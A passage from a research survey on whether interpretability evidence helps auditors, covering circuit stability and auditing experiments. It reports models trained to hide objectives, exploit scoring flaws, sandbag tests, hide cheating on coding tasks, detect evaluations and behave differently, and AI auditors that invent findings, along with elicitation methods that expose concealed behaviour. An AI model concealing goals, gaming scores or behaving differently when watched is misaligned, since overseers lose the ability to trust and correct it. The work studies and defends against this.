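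The analyst would also have to keep only the connections in each circuit, whereas many studies keep every outgoing connection of any part the circuit includes. In the copying task, keeping the extra connections raised the measured accuracy of the shared connections by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

The result would affect what analysts can claim to someone relying on the model. If the circuits are interchangeable, analysts might agree that the model copies the name that was not repeated, even if they cannot agree on which layers do it. That would be enough to predict the model's decisions, but not to repair it.

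### Why a new sample of prompts can change a circuit

Two analysts can also disagree because of sampling error, which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) study in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. A connection's importance varies between prompts, so an analyst uses a sample to estimate its average importance over all prompts of a certain kind, then keeps the connections that score above a cutoff.

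In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score was often about half its average. Computing exact scores is slow, so analysts usually estimate them from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in activations. With one common gradient-based method, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

When a circuit includes only connections above an importance cutoff, this noise can change which ones are included. Suppose a connection has an average importance of 1.05, with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 1. The average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the connection will fall below the cutoff in about 31% of samples. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this drops to 16%. One connection near the cutoff makes little difference, but a circuit may have many.

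Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from their original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit each time. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. Circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8.

Their circuits also disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so better circuits might be more stable. Méloux and colleagues say a unique circuit could still exist, because some of the instability may come from noise that better methods could remove.

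Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, removed some of the variation between circuits found from different samples. The usual method changes the corrupted input into the clean one in small steps and averages the gradients, weighting each step equally. Their method weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with the usual method, and often more.

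Even with better estimates, the circuits still depended on how the prompts were worded. When GPT-2 small had to match verbs to subjects, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Wu and colleagues saw similar differences in the name task and in Pythia-160M, and training models to use fewer connections did not remove them. Méloux and colleagues, however, had found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits when they paraphrased prompts. Both results can hold because a circuit averaged over many templates may stay the same even if individual templates use different parts of it.

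The decision class in a mechanism claim therefore has to specify the wording as well as the task. People can phrase a request in endless ways, so Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers every phrasing. An auditor could still hold back some templates and test whether the circuit works on them.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Analysts who describe a mechanism with features from a sparse autoencoder also have to choose how many entries its dictionary has. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that this choice affects which features an analyst finds.

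"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same model. Some could replace entries that the smaller dictionary already had. Others improved its reconstruction of the activations when added, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. But training a further sparse autoencoder on the entries themselves showed that many were combinations, so a larger dictionary is not just a more complete list of basic concepts. An entry for "Einstein", for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

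One analyst might report that an answer depends on an Einstein feature, and another that it depends on features for scientists and Germany. These reports may be compatible, but they suggest different experiments. Removing the Germany feature might also affect answers about Berlin, while removing the Einstein feature might not. Before relying on either report, an auditor could check whether both predict the same results when these features are removed.

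### Repeats on larger models

Circuits can be quite stable in larger models if analysts keep their settings fixed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for a circuit three times, with a different set of prompts each time, in each of four models: GPT-2 and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Within each model, the circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. Random connections, by contrast, restored hardly any of the model's performance.

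Changing the search method had a much larger effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two methods for finding the heads and MLPs involved in a task, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The method therefore influenced the circuit more than the task did.

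These circuits had another problem that repeating the analysis with the same method would not reveal. With the method that gave the 0.56 overlap, about 89% of the parts in the circuit for a typical example also appeared in the circuits for most other examples of the task. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit; the difference averaged 0.7 percentage points. Analysts using this method might agree on the parts, but only because those parts matter for nearly everything the model does.

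When Li and Subramani looked for circuits of individual neurons instead, removing a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit. But only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits. Preliminary results suggested that building circuits from features does not solve the problem either.

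| What changed between analyses | Models | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Set of prompts, in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* | GPT-2 and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters | 0.8 to 1.0 (range) |
| Sample of prompts, in Méloux and colleagues | GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B | 0.56 |
| Search method, in Li and Subramani | Five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters | 0.23 |
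| All seven choices, in Mahale | GPT-2 small | 0.14 |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because the circuits differ in size and Li and Subramani counted parts instead of connections. Still, an analyst who reruns one method on new prompts may see much closer agreement than an analyst who tries a second method.

One response is to report only the parts of a circuit that appear under every reasonable setting. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) applied nine combinations of thresholds to circuits made of features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The resulting circuits had average overlaps of 0.33 and 0.35. Parekh then kept only the connections that appeared under all nine combinations. Across 20 prompts, patching the features joined by these connections moved the output 57% as far towards another prompt's answer as patching every feature found under any combination. Patching an equal number of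 random features moved it 20% as far.

The surviving connections are therefore better evidence of the mechanism than any single circuit, at least for the short factual questions that Parekh used. But all nine circuits came from the same search method, so a second method might not find the same connections.

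## Experiments that give an auditor internal evidence and score the result

Knowing a model's mechanism might not help an auditor judge the model, even if every analyst found the same mechanism. To measure whether internal evidence helps, researchers train a hidden rule or behaviour into a model, give auditors different kinds of evidence about the model, and score each auditor's conclusions against the known answer. Researchers often call such a model a "model organism".

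An auditor with access to a model's activations can usually also prompt the model, and may have some of its training data. Any of these could reveal the behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether the activations helped. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this problem the elicitation confounder. If the auditor could have found the answer by prompting the model, success with an internal tool is not evidence that the tool helped.

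### Predicting decisions from ten examples

To control for this, Zhong and colleagues varied how much a model reveals when asked to explain itself. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each case had ten named fields, such as a car's colour or the level of human oversight. The hidden rule behind the decisions was a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of these fields. For example, a rule might make the model violate the policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

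A third of the models learned only the decisions. Another third also learned to give the true reason for each decision. The rest learned to give a confident but false reason, based on fields the rule did not use.

Each auditor saw the same ten randomly chosen cases with the model's decisions and had to predict its decisions in 90 others. The auditor was usually a pair of language models, with GPT-5.1 writing down a rule and GPT-4.1 applying it. One auditor had only the ten decisions. Another also read the model's explanations, which Zhong and colleagues obtained by starting the model's answer with its decision and the word "because". The others each had the output of one internal tool for the same ten cases:

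- Gradient attribution measures how strongly the model's preference for "yes" over "no" responds to small changes in each field. Relevance patching is a refined version.
- The logit lens converts activations from the middle layers into scores for the next word, as if the model stopped there.
- Sparse autoencoders supply the most relevant features, with automated descriptions.
- Circuit tracing supplies a graph of the features that contributed to the decision.

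The table shows the percentage of decisions that each auditor predicted correctly. The last row gives the score of a program that considers only decision trees consistent with the ten examples and predicts by taking a vote among them.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Models with no explanation training | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain misleadingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
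| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, no internal tool did better than reading the explanations. None of these auditors had both an explanation and an internal tool, so the comparison does not show whether a tool would add anything to a truthful explanation. When the explanations were missing or misleading, the two gradient methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens did not reliably improve it.

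The decision-tree program did about as well as gradient attribution without using the models' internals. Relevance patching did about 3 points better than the program on two of the three kinds of model. However, the program had the advantage of using the form of the rule, which an auditor of a real system would seldom know.

Internal evidence was more useful for finding out which fields mattered. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that the auditor names:

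F1 = 2 × (share of named fields that are correct) × (share of correct fields named) / (sum of the two shares).

If a rule uses two fields and the auditor names both plus a wrong one, two-thirds of the named fields are correct and all of the rule's fields are found, so F1 is 80%. For models with no explanation training, relevance patching raised the average F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. With four-field rules, it raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Ten examples were too few to work out a complicated rule's thresholds, but the tool could still identify many of the right fields. The accuracy figures therefore understate the tool's value to someone who wants to know whether a lending model uses ethnicity.

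The advantage also shrank as the auditor saw more examples of the model's decisions. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points when explanations were absent or misleading. Internal evidence partly substituted for more testing, a trade-off that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also examines.

### Why most of the tools did not help

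Zhong and colleagues then checked what the tools' scores measured. In 80 of the car-buying models, they calculated how much of the variation in each tool's field scores came from which field was scored, what value it had, and whether the hidden rule used it.

Whether the rule used the field explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores beyond what the other two factors explained. It explained only 2% for the logit lens, while the identity of the field explained 47%. The logit lens might therefore give colour a high score in every model, including those that ignore colour, and probes have the same weakness.

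Better use of the existing tools helped only a little. Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. The best version was 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching, and most of that gain was within the margin of error. The agent tried sparse autoencoder features, attention weights and other internal signals, but found no new source of useful information.

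Zhong and colleagues consider these results worrying because the setting was easy, with a small model, clearly labelled fields and simple rules. But the setting also favoured gradient attribution, because the auditor had to find the fields that matter and gradient attribution gives a number for each field. A tool that describes concepts might do better where the reason for a decision isn't a labelled part of the input. The auditors also could not choose which cases to test, though a real auditor usually could.

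### A limit on what any internal tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any tool. They compare the best possible predictions from the observed decisions and the model's explanation with the best possible predictions once the auditor also has the tool's output:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I).

I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's decision in a new case, beyond what the auditor could infer from the earlier decisions, the explanation and the new case itself. It is again measured in nats.

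To see why, let p be the probability of "yes" before the auditor uses the tool. The best guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If the tool's output changes the probability of "yes" to q, the chance of guessing right changes by at most the difference between p and q. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the average size of that difference for a given amount of information.

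If I is 0.005 nats, the gain can be no more than √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. An evenly balanced yes-or-no decision contains about 0.69 nats, so in principle a tool could achieve that gain with less than 1% of the missing information. The limit is therefore loose and will seldom prove that a tool is useless. It is most informative when I is zero, for example when a truthful explanation and the observed decisions already determine what the model will do. In that case, no internal tool can improve the prediction.

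The same theorem implies that the gain is never negative for an ideal auditor, who can ignore useless evidence, but real auditors are worse at ignoring it.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In many auditing experiments, the auditor does not know what kind of behaviour to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

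This is good evidence that people can uncover an objective a model was trained to conceal. It is much weaker evidence of what internal tools contributed, because four teams are too few to separate the effects of tools, training data and skill, and a team can't repeat the audit with different evidence once it knows the answer. One technique from the game needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and the model may then reveal something it has learned to withhold in its own replies.

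*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes similar limits in a game about models that deliberately do badly on tests. The game had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate detection rates. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders, probes and some other promising methods only after the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training either on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either using only examples of answers that revealed nothing or also penalising confessions. This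 gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the experiment it had one additional tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools did not use internal evidence. The success rate rose to 58.0% when a second language model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Two similar tools, which generated user messages or the beginnings of answers, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The same three techniques were no better than chat when the investigator had to write the prompts itself.

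What internal tools added depended on how the researchers had trained the models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of an internal tool on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Good examples only | +6.7 points |
| From conversations | Good examples only | Less than 1 point either way |
| From documents | Good examples and penalties | −3.5 points |
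| From conversations | Good examples and penalties | −3.8 points |

Internal tools clearly helped only in the top row, and even there prompting did much better. Having these models continue plain text revealed the behaviour in 86.6% of audits. The models had learned the behaviour from documents, which plain-text prompts can lead them to reproduce, so much of this success may have come from recovering training data from their outputs. An auditor who already had the documents would probably not have needed the tool.

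An internal tool can seem more useful than it is when it is compared only with chat. For example, some audits tested whether an investigator could discover that a model opposed AI regulation. Among models trained on documents and taught, using only good examples, not to confess, chat found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. Features from a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by pointing the investigator towards AI policy, and activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But two of the prompting tools raised it to 15. In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No internal tool helped, while generating user messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned it.

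### Relevant evidence that the auditor did not use

Some internal tools supplied relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for cheating.

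Other tools misled the investigator. Steering a model towards honesty means adding to its activations a pattern that researchers have linked to honest answers. This steering often produced confessions to faults the model did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

The problem also arose with behavioral evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through many test scenarios. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and they succeeded slightly less often. The figures measure only how useful the evidence was to Haiku 4.5, and a more capable investigator might make better use of all these tools.

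The scoring counts an investigator as successful even if it makes one right guess and nine false accusations. This suits an early search for possible problems but not a final judgement about whether to rely on a model. Rosu and Wang (2026) ran into this difficulty when training AI auditors in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They first rewarded auditors for how alarming their findings were, and then tried rewarding them for identifying a planted behaviour. These auditors learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established.

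Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two audits of the same model and half the training cases had nothing planted in them. They found that these clean cases were necessary to keep false alarms low. The best auditor came to rely on controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the answers instead of pressing for a confession. An experiment on internal tools could also give auditors some clean models and count how often each tool leads to a false accusation.

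### Comparing neurons before and after training

Shone and Dunlap used neurons to audit models when the auditor also has the base version, from before the behaviour was planted. They compared each neuron in the two versions to find those behind the new behaviour. Their planted behaviours included backdoors, which a particular trigger activates. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data.

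This approach can find a behaviour from the weights without the training data, but the base model is itself valuable evidence because it shows what training changed, so the auditor does not have to search everything the model can do. A commercial developer may not provide a base model, and the base model might already have a behaviour that arose during the original training. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, which would make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones.

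Shone and Dunlap's most informative test concerned unlearning, training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They used public models that other researchers had trained to forget facts useful for cyberattacks. Some scored close to 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, about as well as guessing.

*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), reports that the researchers stopped asking the models for a letter from A to D and instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the answers themselves. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. An auditor can therefore discover that much of the information is still there from the model's output probabilities alone, without any knowledge of its neurons.

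Looking at the neurons helped explain how the unlearning had hidden the answers. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Some unlearning methods seemed to work like a backdoor, with text about cybersecurity triggering activity that disrupted the model's calculations. Others let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it near the output. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations made the right answer rank first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%.

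A regulator deciding whether to rely on the unlearning could reject it based on the output probabilities. The internal evidence would be more useful to a developer trying to design a method that actually removes the knowledge.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

An internal tool that finds planted behaviours may be less useful for natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search open models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour. The agent then edited the prompts to find out what caused it.

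In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the rest of the program unchanged. The original names had apparently led the model to treat the first input as an upper limit.

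Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. It could consult one of three tools up to five times: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words.

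None of the tools improved the predictions for either main target model. For Gemma-3-27B, the researchers used 1,294 proposed edits to measure the probability that the predictor would rate an edit that mattered above one that did not. The tools changed this probability by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor, and when the researchers ran an overnight search for better instructions and settings.

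The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier experiments with planted behaviours. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that its autoencoders helped AI agents audit a deliberately misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues think such tools helped because planted behaviours often put something conspicuous into the activations. If a model has a secret word, the word may be active in a conversation that never mentions it, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place.

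The randomNum case has nothing so conspicuous. The words "max" and "min" are in the prompt, and the mistaken range is in the answer. The auditor needs to know that the words caused the mistake, and the tools rarely showed this. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal relationship in only 0.6% of cases.

A tool's suggested explanations may also contribute less than they appear to. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of an odd behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour without the tool's output and asked for possible causes. For every case, the published cause was among the first three suggestions in at least 6 of 10 attempts. A tool can still help an auditor choose between plausible causes, but naming the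 right one does not by itself show that the tool supplied a new idea.

These results apply only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor use ablation or patching, because that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The results are therefore not evidence against mechanism claims based on successful interventions, but they do suggest that a readable description of a model's activations is a poor substitute for intervening.

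All the behaviours in this test also had causes that an auditor could check by editing the prompt, which would leave little need for an internal tool. Karvonen and colleagues use these cases as a stand-in for harder questions, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested without saying so. They acknowledge that the tools might perform differently on those questions.

### Internal evidence from the wrong case

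An auditor can also reach the right conclusion while citing evidence that does not support it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) studied this with 60 passages from laws and other documents about AI governance. The AI auditor was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model by current standards. It wrote ten reports on each passage's main requirements and exceptions, each with a different package of evidence, for a total of 600 reports.

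One package contained surface evidence, such as important sentences from the passage. Another contained internal evidence about how a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, had processed the passage. A hybrid package combined the two. As a control, Yoo supplied internal evidence from a different passage without telling the auditor.

Human reviewers scored the reports from these four packages from 1 to 5. For misuse, a higher score is worse.

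| Evidence in the package | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With internal evidence alone, the auditor's reports were about as correct as with surface evidence, but the reviewers found less support in the passage for the reports' claims. When the auditor received evidence from the wrong passage, 39 of 60 reports still scored at least 4 for correctness, although all 60 received the worst possible score for misuse. Because the auditor could also read the right passage, it often reached a reasonable conclusion, but it then cited irrelevant evidence to support it. Only 3 of these 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

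The number of citations did not reveal the problem. Reports cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence when the internal evidence was genuine and 9.65 when it came from the wrong passage. The auditor was especially likely to cite sparse autoencoder features, which came with readable labels such as "transparency" and "accountability". It cited 93% of these features when they belonged to the passage and 96% when they did not.

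Yoo's separate patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B supported a much narrower conclusion than these labels suggest. For questions about whether a rule required, allowed or prohibited something, patching the last token in layer 7 or 8 restored some of the model's preference for the right answer. The effect disappeared when Yoo changed the prompt style, and it did not appear for a second type of question, about who held authority.

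The hybrid package produced the most useful reports, perhaps because the surface evidence kept the auditor's attention on the passage. But it also contained about 23 pieces of evidence, compared with about 3 in the surface package, so Yoo cannot tell whether the reports improved because the package combined surface and internal evidence or because it contained more evidence. Internal evidence was also unlikely to help with this task, because the meaning of a law does not depend on what happens inside Gemma. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how an auditor can misuse internal findings than of how valuable they can be when the auditor is investigating the model itself.

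The test with the wrong evidence would be easy to repeat in other audits. A developer could give reviewers the correct internal evidence for some decisions and evidence from unrelated decisions for others. If the reviewers were equally confident in both cases, their confidence would not depend on whether the evidence was relevant.

### Greater reliance or more accurate reliance

Yoo did not test whether people would make the same mistake as the small model. There is reason to worry that they would, because the user study of "trust junk" found that complicated but irrelevant explanations could increase people's support for a discriminatory model. A controlled study of reliance has to include cases where the system is wrong, and count separately how often people follow it when it is wrong and when it is right.

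Suppose that without an explanation, people accept 70% of a system's right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The difference is 30 percentage points both times, so by this measure the explanation has made people more willing to accept recommendations but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

If accepting a right recommendation and rejecting a wrong one both count as good decisions, the effect of the explanation depends on how good the system already is:

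| System | Good decisions per 100 without the explanation | Good decisions per 100 with it |
|---|---|---|
| Right in 80 of 100 cases | 68 | 80 |
| Right in 30 of 100 cases | 63 | 55 |

A study that used only the better system would find that the explanation improved people's decisions. But if the system became less accurate after deployment, the same explanation would do harm, and it would not help people notice the drop in accuracy.

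## What developers have learned from internal evidence about real systems

Developers who investigate their own commercial models have no planted answer to compare their conclusions with, so they can only check whether different kinds of evidence agree. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and its investigation of why several Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests. Both efforts used natural language autoencoders, one of the tools that failed to improve predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments.

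### Turning an activation into words and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build a natural language autoencoder from two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbalizer, describes the activation from one layer at one token in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the prediction is close, the paragraphs must contain much of the information in the activation.

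Training has three steps:

1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would most need to keep track of at the point where each snippet breaks off.
2. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
3. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions of new activations. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions that lead to good reconstructions more likely, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its errors.

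The measure of success is

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The score usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and 0.6 to 0.8 after the third.

This score doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. When the researchers skipped the summaries in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising. So they checked the finished tools for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to come from the ordinary meaning of the words.

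Individual statements can still be false. For a couplet about a hungry rabbit, the verbalizer's output included the false claim that the text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the score improved. All these checks concern the text the model was reading, which anyone can look up. An auditor wants statements about how the model interprets that text, but nobody has correct answers to check those against.

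Even an accurate description, like a probe, shows an auditor only what information an activation contains, not which parts of the model use it or how, so it is not a claim about mechanism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this and recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses to test with other methods.

### Three investigations of Claude Opus 4.6

During the audit, the researchers investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model switched, and before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In four other conversations, the descriptions also referred early to the language the model later switched to, while references to other foreign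 languages stayed near zero.

The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found examples like this, which is good corroboration because it does not depend on the autoencoder. Retraining the model without those examples to see whether the behaviour disappeared would have been a stronger test, but they do not report doing so.

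The second case, also from the audit, looked like dishonesty. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

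They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" when the model answered. This supports the account of where the number came from. It supports the claim about intent much less, because a model that meant to hide the conflict could have taken the number from the same place.

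The third case comes from a separate experiment with an artificial task. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added random values.

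This is the best evidence of the three that a description identified something that affects the decision, because the edited text never mentioned odd numbers. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. A similar edit to the rabbit couplet, changing the planned rhyme to "mouse", worked only about half the time. When they replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of pushing it in that direction, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme at all. The successful edits may therefore have needed a stronger push than anything that occurs when the model runs normally.

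### Suspicion that the model does not write down

Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that a clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Anthropic used the autoencoders to look for signs that the model was classifying a scenario as a test even when it didn't write this.

For each conversation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the conversation as showing awareness if an automated grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the results:

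| Conversations | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | Less than 1% |

A conversation counts as aware if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so even a small error rate can inflate the measure. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 22% of conversations (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) would count as aware. The low figure for ordinary use shows that such mistakes are rare there, but they could be more common when the text looks like an exam question.

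Two further checks address this. In the first, the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a request from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. In the second, they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and measured awareness rose and fell as expected.

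The measure evidently responds to something related to testing, but it misses many cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected that suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested.

An auditor also needs to know whether the suspicion changes what the model does. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team at Google DeepMind, Nanda describes how Anthropic dealt with this in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had learned to recognise them. Researchers found the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference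 from its activations during the tests. The model then seemed to stop treating them as tests, and the researchers could go back to measuring its behaviour.

Here internal evidence gave the developer a reason to question a perfect score and a way to test again, without anyone needing to know the mechanism that produced the good behaviour. But subtracting a pattern can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so the repeat tests need the same random controls as any other intervention.

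### A benchmark, and the cases that lack one

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the autoencoders on a version of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. The model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in scoring, and an AI auditor had to find that objective behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. With an autoencoder and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other internal tools.

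The autoencoder helped, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also had an advantage that a real audit would lack, because they read activations from just before the middle of the model, where an earlier team had already found a feature for this objective. Autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed individual habits but not the objective that connected them. When the auditor could search the documents that had taught the model about the scoring flaws, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Developers can often search such documents when they investigate their own models.

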